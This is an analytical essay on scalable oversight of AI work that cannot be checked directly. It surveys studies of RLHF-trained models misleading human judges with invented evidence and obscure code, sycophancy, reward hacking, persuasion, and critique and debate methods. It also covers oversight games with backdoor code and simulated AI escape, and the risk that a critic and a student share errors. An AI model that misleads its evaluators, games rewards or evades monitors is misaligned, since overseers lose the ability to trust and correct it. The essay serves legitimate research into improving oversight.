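Christiano was less sure that a model's aims would carry over from short tasks to long ones. If developers train a system on people's verdicts after a week and evaluate it after a year, but care about the verdict after a century, he saw a significant chance that it would do well at one year and fail later. Ngo saw a reason for hope in the early stages of training. A model then encounters instructions constantly, has little idea of how people rate it and is not yet good at fooling them, so following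 instructions may be the more natural thing to learn. Christiano thought models were already responding to quirks in how people label their work. He put the chance that a serious effort produces the intended kind of generalization between 25% and 75%.

The central question is hard to settle by experiment because both aims produce behaviour that looks good while anyone is checking. METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol gives some support to Christiano's concern, since extracting the expected answer earns a high score without doing the task. But those tasks were scored automatically, and METR believes evaluation prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. There is separate evidence on how models behave on long runs that nobody can fully check.

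### Length, difficulty and novelty

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need for a software task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, with models failing more often on longer tasks. It suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the same pattern in the company's own research work. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

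The kind of work made a larger difference in the same data. Agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79% of the time, at launching them 35%, and at writing code for the systems that serve models 25%. OpenAI did not control for length, so part of the gap may come from monitoring tasks being shorter. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, which would be impossible if length alone determined success.

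Length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In OSWorld 2.0, tasks that people found easy were often hard for agents.

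The same number of hours can also describe different tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success on real work at about 9 minutes of human time inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's measure gives about four hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam attributes part of the gap to automatic scoring, which favours clearly defined tasks over messy ones. Another part comes from how human time is measured. METR times professionals who start each task without background knowledge, while a company's own engineer might do the same work up to ten times faster, so METR would record it as a longer task.

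Some short tasks, like the one-line forecast for 2040, are hard to check. In one exercise in METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An argument may take minutes to read, but experts can disagree about it for decades. Sorting the laboratory's work by length alone would wrongly put the argument among the checkable tasks and the month-long rewrite among the uncheckable ones.

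To separate the effect of length from the things that come with it, the laboratory could train a model on one kind of patch and vary only the size, for example an hour, a day and a week of human work, all with complete tests. If the success rate falls about as fast as expected from the errors on the short patches, accumulated slips may be enough to explain the failures. A faster fall would suggest a problem that appears only in longer work, such as forgotten constraints. Even the week-long patches would be limited to work for which writing complete tests is practical.

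## Studies of human judges: approval and correctness

A laboratory that cannot test a piece of work has to rely on *approval*, a human judge's verdict that the work is good, whether or not it is correct. Judges tend to approve more wrong work as the work gets harder to check. Training on their approval can make the problem worse, because it favours the wrong work they approve.

### What a student learns from approved answers

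Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. Judges approve 90% of the right answers, which is 27. If they also approve 10% of the 70 wrong answers, that adds 7, so 27 of the 34 approved answers are right, or 79%. If they approve 30% of the wrong answers, that adds 21, so only 27 of the 48 approved answers are right, or 56%.

Training makes approved answers more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the trained student gives each kind of answer as often as it occurred among the approved ones. It would then be right 79% or 56% of the time, up from 30%. The effect of a second round of training depends on why the judges approved the wrong answers.

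If the judges approved wrong answers through random slips, they will approve the same share of wrong answers in the second round, and the student will improve again. Random slips slow the training but don't misdirect it. But suppose the judges always approve one kind of wrong answer, such as one that cites an invented statistic, and always reject the others. After the first round, all of the student's wrong answers are of that kind. The judges now approve 100% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so more training makes it worse.

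| Share of the student's answers that are right | Judges approve 10% of wrong answers | Judges approve 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% |
| After one round | 79% | 56% |
| After two rounds, random slips | 97% | 79% |
| After two rounds, one kind of error always approved | 78% | 54% |

In the bottom right cell, the student answers correctly slightly more than half the time and invents statistics the rest of the time. Judges would approve about 95% of its answers.

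### What makes judges miss errors

Lack of time is one cause. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues, for example, got about half of the questions wrong when they had only five minutes for a long story.

Judges who can't check everything may rely on features they can see quickly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had people evaluate language models' answers over three rounds. They tended to judge dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that people can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced by checking, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences.

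Accuracy also depends on what the judge has to decide. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared human labels with several automatic ways of scoring customer-service agents. A language model that judged whether an agent had completed its task correctly passed 39.9% of wrong results and failed only 1.8% of right ones. If that judge assessed a model that is right 30% of the time, only 51% of the answers it approved would be right. Human annotators also found it hard to judge whether an agent had followed its rules, and none of the four automatic evaluators matched the human labels on this question better than always answering "compliant" would have.

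### Approval up, correctness flat

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training. They used two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a contest problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset.

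The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using RLHF. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

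Human judges then assessed the outputs without knowing which came from the trained model. The question task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The programming task had 10 judges, who were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers paid judges more for correct verdicts.

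| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward model, while approval rose by 9.4 points.

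Random guessing would be wrong on half of the questions with two possible answers. The judges were wrong on more than 40% before any RLHF, so they already could not check these questions at any reasonable error rate. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong on more than half.

The judges put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges in each setting made more errors after training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

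### How the trained models misled people

The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers often made the error easy to notice, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because the argument's statistics seemed to support it.

The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges had trouble following them and relied on running tests. One wrong program passed all four tests its judge wrote, and the judge was 100% confident that it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The model had never trained on the judges' tests, but it had learned to write programs that passed simple tests.

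On programs, two judges' verdicts also correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with correctness (0.49), so the judges probably shared some errors.

The researchers also tested whether they could detect the errors from the model's internal activations. They adapted a method that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own RLHF-trained model, the method did little better than guessing.

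A control experiment replaced the imperfect reward with the true one, so the model was rewarded only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before. On programs, the judges became more confident and better calibrated. On questions, they often chose "unsure", because the training rewarded the right choice but not a good explanation. The control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, taught the models to mislead people.

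### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two problems in the question task. The training program cut the passages so short that the remaining text did not contain the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It also did not give the reward model any of the passage. The student therefore could not learn to be right, and the reward model could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

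Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the student and the reward model, switched to a newer student that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer student and its prompts, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, as it had in the original experiment, so that fall also depended on the older student or its prompts.

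The critics did not repeat the human study, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In programming, the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming effect. The programming result therefore seems the more reliable one, although it comes from only ten judges.

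The original researchers reply in the same post that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real judges do not have time to check a long article for every answer. The critics object that the researchers never mentioned this in the paper and presented their set-up as standard practice.

The disputed choice to hide the passage from the reward model matters to a laboratory whose work cannot be checked, because such a reward model resembles a reviewer who cannot judge encryption code. Training with it improved the arguments but not the answers, while training with a reward model that could consult the passage improved the answers. Neither version of the experiment covers the laboratory's case, which lies between the two because its reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the encryption patches but the student may have it.

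### Similar effects in other models

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised both the share of replies that got a perfect rating and the frequency of misleading language. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric and unverified claims each became about 9 points more common, weasel words about 10, and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) about 8. On a benchmark about politics, the increases were smaller, between 4 and 10 points.

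Judges can also reward the wrong thing even when they are able to check the answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model encouraging a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

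In these cases people were saying which reply they liked rather than which was correct. A laboratory can reduce this problem by asking its reviewers a narrower question, such as whether a patch works, but this helps only if they can tell.

### Persuasion without a right answer

AI systems can also change people's minds on questions that have no answer key. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and human experts persuaded ordinary survey participants in online chats. Participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

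The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than random laypeople did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the donated share by 21.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised it by 6.6.

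These results don't measure error. A person who changes her mind about a tax has not necessarily made a mistake. A good argument for a correct patch can persuade a reviewer without leading to an error, and a reviewer can miss a bug that nobody tried to hide. Hackenburg and colleagues also prompted the AI to persuade, whereas Wen and colleagues never asked their models to mislead anyone.

The persuasion study is still relevant to checking because it examined whether listeners noticed false claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A reviewer who reads a long, dense explanation of a patch may have similar trouble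 noticing false claims, though the study did not test reviewers.

Two findings suggest limits to the AI's persuasiveness. When the researchers restricted it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This fading makes no difference to training labels, however, because the laboratory records the verdict while the judge is still convinced.

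### The same label with a different meaning

Misplaced approval means that, after training, a judge's approval no longer implies the same chance that the answer is right. This can happen even when the questions are exactly the same as before and every answer has a verdict, so it is a different problem from a shift in the inputs or a missing verdict.

Let r be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that judges approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate A is r · a + (1 − r) · b, and solving for r gives

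r = (A − b) / (a − b)

With a = 90% and b = 30%, an approval rate of 48% means that 30% of the answers are right, as in the first example. Suppose training raises approval to 62%. If the laboratory still uses the old rates, it will conclude that 53% of the answers are right. But if training has raised b to 50%, the share is still 30%. Changes of about this size occurred in the programming task, where b rose from 29.6% to 47.9% and approval rose by 14.3 points.

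The laboratory would have to measure a and b again after each round of training, which requires correct answers for some of the new model's outputs.

Reweighting can't fix this, because it changes how much each verdict counts, not the verdicts themselves. In the earlier example with single-file and multi-file patches, the student's true accuracy is 92.5% on the checked patches and 88.5% overall. Suppose reviewers judge single-file patches perfectly but approve half of the bad multi-file ones. They then approve 85% of multi-file patches, although only 70% are right. The laboratory measures 94.0% on the checked patches, which is 1.5 points too high, and estimates 92.4% overall after reweighting, which is 3.9 points too high. The second gap is larger because reweighting gives more weight to multi-file patches, which reviewers judge worst.

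Expansion doesn't fix this either. The theorem by Lang and colleagues needs the neighbouring examples to be correctly labelled, but if reviewers approve every patch with a timing error, the labelled patches most similar to an unchecked one with that error are all wrongly marked as working. A student model that learns to make the same mistake agrees with the reviewers on all these patches, so the laboratory sees few disagreements and gets no warning.

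The theorem also weakens as labels get worse. Its limit on the student's error multiplies the share of non-robust inputs by 1 + α / (1 − 2α), where α is the share of wrong labels. For wrong programs, α is the rate at which judges approve them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, this multiplier would rise from 1.7 at the start of training to 12.4 at the end. On the question task, judges approved more than half of the wrong answers after training, so the theorem no longer applies.

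### Better judges, more time or fewer tasks

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that laboratories choose and train their judges more carefully, use software that makes an AI agent point out its most important decisions, and use the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing what the others think. They expect these measures to fall short on the hardest tasks because human judgment is fundamentally limited.

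Wen and colleagues had already screened their judges, keeping 35 of 45 for the question task and 10 of 20 for programming. In the question task, they dropped people with low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. They did not compare more and less skilled judges, so the experiment does not show how much extra expertise would help. In the persuasion study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Judges can also work with AI assistants, but those assistants can be wrong too.

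More time should help judges who have the skill but can't read everything in the time allowed. The answer key for the question task came from three to five people per question, who had no time limit. But 1,000 verdicts take 250 to 500 hours at 15 to 30 minutes per story, compared with 50 hours at three minutes each.

To judge some work, people need to see its consequences rather than spend longer reading it. *RLHS* (2025) trained models on feedback that accounted for simulated later outcomes. Models trained on immediate feedback left people more satisfied at the time, but those trained with hindsight gave advice that served people better. The method depends on a good simulation, which may be hard to build for a new economic policy or an unfamiliar kind of research.

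The laboratory could also train only on work that its judges assess reliably. The control experiment supports this, since an accurate reward improved correctness with much less harm to the judges' accuracy. But the laboratory would then have to rely on the student applying what it learned to the remaining 400 pieces.

The laboratory also has to keep checking that its judges are reliable, because a judge who was accurate on the old model's work may not be accurate on the new model's. In the example where approval rose from 48% to 62%, the share of approved answers that were right fell from 56% to 44%. Slower, more expert judges could detect that fall by rechecking a few hundred approved answers after each round of training. If they found it, the laboratory could stop using the original judges' verdicts before the next round.

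## Studies of assisted judges: how far AI help extends checking

With AI help, the laboratory's reviewers may be able to check some of the 400 pieces of work that they cannot check alone. A model might, for example, point out a timing error in a patch and supply an input that triggers it.

Suppose 280 of the 400 pieces are right and 120 are wrong. Working alone, the reviewers approve 90% of the right pieces and 50% of the wrong ones, so 252 of the 312 approved pieces are right, or 81%. With an AI model's help, they catch more faults but also believe some false alarms. They approve 80% of the right pieces and 20% of the wrong ones, so 224 of the 248 approved pieces are right, or 90%. The labels are much better, but the reviewers still approve 20% of the wrong pieces, so the work remains uncheckable by the laboratory's 5% standard.

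### Written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise short summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. People looked for faults in the summaries, either alone or after seeing eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

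People might also accept critiques that are false. To test this, the researchers asked some writers to hide a flaw in a summary. Help raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27% to 45%, still less than half. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted people to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted people, so the help added few false complaints.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, so each program contained a known bug. Their model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer imaginary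 bugs than the model alone.

The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with programming. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rechecked such answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much in 6% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group.

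Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also included more imaginary ones. The programs were short, and none spanned several files. The team did not train a model on the improved labels. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent errors in the labels could make training worse.

A critic can also fail to explain a fault it can detect. Saunders and colleagues had their model write two summaries and keep the better one, choosing either by its own yes-or-no judgment of whether a summary was flawed or by how severe people found the critiques it wrote. Choosing by the model's own judgment gave better summaries, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The models seem to have detected some flaws that they did not put into words, so a reviewer could not use them.

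### Debate between models

A reviewer with a single adviser hears only one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims. When people were unsure of their first answer, the models were equally persuasive for both. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive than arguments for true ones only when people were already confident of the correct answer. Reviewers who cannot judge encryption code will usually be unsure.

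In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer the researchers assign, right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and a tool checked that each quotation was genuine.

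| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating several versions and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. This raised judges' accuracy when there were two debaters but lowered it when there was a lone consultant. The debate result is useful because a laboratory can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

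However, the judges in this experiment lacked information that the debaters could supply by quoting. A reviewer can usually read the whole patch but may still not understand it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the earlier experiments and report that when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate does not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

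Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied that harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, which could see everything, judged whether the solution was right. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, while they rejected right ones about as often as under consultancy.

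The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. In the two failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic took part. People may react similarly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was hard to give useful help to judges who saw the output of an AI system they knew was usually right.

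Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim the pattern holds for tasks a program cannot verify. They suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic. The laboratory could do this on its 600 checked pieces, but a critic that beats the reviewers there may not beat them on encryption code. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the laboratory may not need full debates to label its work.

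People seem to benefit from debate on unfamiliar or disputed facts, although the gains are modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Carro and colleagues tested debate on obscure scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

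The researchers also tested whether a debate about one claim improved judgments of a related claim that nobody had debated. The laboratory has a similar question, since it would like help on one patch to make its reviewers better at judging the next. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer, but the p-value is 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

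When language models judged the same topics, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. According to the same review, studies that train models through debate have also had mixed results. In one by Wells and colleagues, training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another by Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) with debate than with ordinary feedback from an AI judge.

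### Splitting the work into parts

Reviewers who cannot judge a whole project may be able to judge its parts. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI therefore have people check the small parts, often with a model's help, and combine the verdicts.

Debate can reduce the number of parts that need checking. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of these on ten more, and each of those on another ten, for a total of 1,000 basic claims. If a critic has to name the claim it disputes at every level, the judge follows one path and checks a single basic claim. This works only if the critic can find the false claim. Elasky and colleagues mention theoretical work on *obfuscated arguments*, which are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate, and on a form of debate meant to reduce that risk.

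Without such a shortcut, reviewers' errors build up over the parts, as they do over the pages of a long report. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of sound parts, a faultless project of 30 parts passes every check only 55% of the time. Relaxing the standard to avoid this lets more real faults through.

Other faults, like the mix-up of cents and euros in the payment system, are not in any single part. The reviewers could check how each pair of parts fits together, but 30 parts make 435 pairs, and some faults appear only when three or more parts interact.

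### Machine-checked proof

Proof-checking software gives the most reliable help where it applies. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The check works equally well for proofs of ten lines and ten thousand, whether or not the author meant to deceive.

The program certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 30 − 50 equals 0. Suppose the laboratory asks for proof that a payment never takes a customer's balance below zero, and the model represents the balance as a natural number. The statement is then true of every payment program, including one that lets a customer with 30 euros spend 50.

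A true and meaningful statement can also leave something out. Software can verify a proof that an encryption routine always returns the right output, but attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from how long the routine takes. A reviewer who does not know about such attacks would not notice that the proved statement does not cover timing.

Formal proof shortens the checking people have to do. Reading a 20-line statement and its definitions is far easier than reading the proof, but it requires an expert who knows what the statement should contain. It is also safer for people to write the statement themselves, because if a model writes both the statement and the proof, training that rewards finished proofs favours statements that are easy to prove. Nobody knows how to state formally that an experiment plan is good.

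### Oversight and the capability gap

Help that works with today's models may fail with stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability between it and the model it supervises. They used Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. They took each model's general ability from its Chatbot Arena rating, and separately rated its skill as overseer and as opponent in four games.

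| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Engels and colleagues expect success in all four games to fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved more as attackers than as overseers.

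The games are simplified, and the researchers only prompted the models to act as opponents, so a model that training had made deceptive might behave differently. The estimates also come from lines fitted to models from 2025 and earlier.

In these games, the stronger model is the overseer's opponent, so a wider gap between them makes oversight harder. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic helps the judge and has to be better than the judge to be useful. The laboratory faces both gaps at once, because the model that helps its reviewers may be a copy of the one they are supervising.

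Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in several steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. The formula then gives these chances:

| Overseer's lead over an opponent of equal ability | One step of 800 points | Two steps of 400 | Four steps of 200 |
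|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 24% | 58% | 68% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Smaller steps help a great deal in the first row and are harmful in the second. The step-by-step approach therefore depends on checking being easier than deceiving when the two models are equally capable.

### Training on slightly harder tasks, again and again

The laboratory can apply the same idea to training. It uses its current model to help reviewers check tasks slightly too hard for them to check alone, trains the next model on their labels, and then uses that model to help them check even harder tasks. The hope is that each increase in difficulty is small, even if the total increase is large.

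Lang and colleagues' theorem on a student's error on unlabelled inputs can show how mistakes might build up. In the worst case, the reviewers add nothing and each student's answers become the labels for the next stage. Suppose that 10% of the first labels are wrong and that, at every stage, the student disagrees with its labels two percentage points more often than the labels are wrong and is not robust on 5% of the new inputs. As before, q is 0.05.

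With c = 0.8, the limit at the first stage is the same 12% as in the earlier example. The second stage puts 12% in place of the 10%, which gives

(1 + 0.12 / 0.76) × 0.05 + (0.14 − 0.096) / (0.8 × 0.76) ≈ 0.13

Later stages work the same way. The table also includes two cases in which assisted reviewers correct some of the wrong labels before each new stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
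|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.8, no corrections | 12% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| c = 0.5, no corrections | 23% | 58% | No limit | No limit |
| c = 0.5, half of the wrong labels corrected | 23% | 26% | 29% | 32% |
| c = 0.5, two-thirds corrected | 23% | 19% | 17% | 16% |

These are upper bounds on the error, so the actual errors can be lower, as they were on unlabelled reviews in the film-review experiment. The bounds hold only if the theorem's assumptions are true at every stage, which the laboratory cannot confirm without the right answers.

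At c = 0.8 the limit levels off at 15%, however many stages follow. At c = 0.5 it reaches 58% at the second stage. The theorem applies only when fewer than half the labels are wrong, so it gives no limit for a third stage.

Corrections can make up for weak expansion only if reviewers find enough of the errors. If reviewers correct half of the wrong labels, the limit keeps rising and passes 50% at the eighth stage, but if they correct two-thirds, it falls. A critic's value in this strategy therefore depends on the share of wrong labels it helps correct, and it has to maintain that share as the tasks get harder.

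### When helper and student share errors

The calculation treats the reviewers' corrections as removing all kinds of error equally. But if the helper is a copy of the student, or learned from the same data, it may miss the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues add that models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.

Suppose a student model writes 100 faulty patches and the reviewers depend on a critic model that catches 60% of faults. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the student's errors, 40 faulty patches get through. But suppose 50 of the patches contain a timing error that neither model can detect. The critic catches 30 of the other 50, so 70 get through, 50 of them with the timing error. Training on the approved patches then teaches the next student to make that error more often, and the next critic may be no better at detecting it.

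Planted bugs may not reveal that a critic misses some kinds of error, because people plant the kinds of bug they can think of. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make. For example, a critic might catch 60% of planted bugs but no timing errors.

Shared errors may not prevent a model from finding faults in its own work, because noticing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Larger versions wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own work improved faster. The researchers caution that they have no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental, and that it might disappear if both skills were trained with reinforcement learning.

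The laboratory could also use a helper that another developer trained on different data. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that diversity helps when several judges discuss a debate. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. But developers train on much of the same public text, so models from different companies may still share some mistakes.

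Debate reduces the risk by rewarding each debater for exposing the other's errors. But if both are copies of one model, neither can expose an error that the model doesn't recognise. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

To estimate how many errors the student and the critic share, the laboratory could pay specialists to recheck a random sample of the student's work without seeing the critiques. Suppose they find 50 faulty patches, and the critic missed 35 of them, or 70%. If the critic misses only 40% of planted bugs, its higher miss rate on the student's patches suggests that its weaknesses overlap with the student's.

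### Judgement and correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a hard research question into parts always produces easy ones. For example, to judge whether a planned AI system is secretly working against its developers, people might need to decide how much they can learn about it from an experiment on a smaller model built to misbehave. Experts can disagree about that too, yet most proposals for splitting up questions assume that a person can judge each part correctly.

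They concede that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. How often this is true of AI safety research is an open question. The experiments on critiques and debate don't resolve it, because their tasks had right answers that somebody could check.

Even correct verdicts on the parts can be hard to combine. In a chain of deductions, the conclusion is true if every part is true. A safety assessment combines probabilities instead, and one false assumption can undermine all of them, as in the earlier example of the ten papers. Comparing the pieces of evidence two at a time may not reveal such a connection. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these three facts determine the third.

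One remedy is to map how the pieces of evidence depend on each other, as safety engineers do with Bayesian networks, but someone has to know about the dependencies to map them. Another is to rely on a few key studies, which simplifies the map but requires trust in whoever picks them.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a third approach, in which an AI agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read closely. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies score. The score measures how well the new studies represent the original ones, so if the originals share a false assumption, the new studies can repeat it and still score well.

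### Finding a gap that small steps cannot cross

The gradual strategy fails if tasks become abruptly harder to check at some point. The laboratory can look for such a point by ordering tasks by difficulty and having specialists audit a sample at each level. If assisted reviewers approve 10% of bad patches at one level and 40% at the next, the step may simply be too large, and the laboratory should add a level in between.

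If the jump remains after several attempts to divide it, the size of the step is probably not the cause. The reviewers may need a concept they either have or lack, such as the idea that timing can leak a key. In the terms of the theorem, the harder patches have too few labelled neighbours with the same right answer, however closely the laboratory spaces its levels. An audit would then find that c stays low even between adjacent levels.

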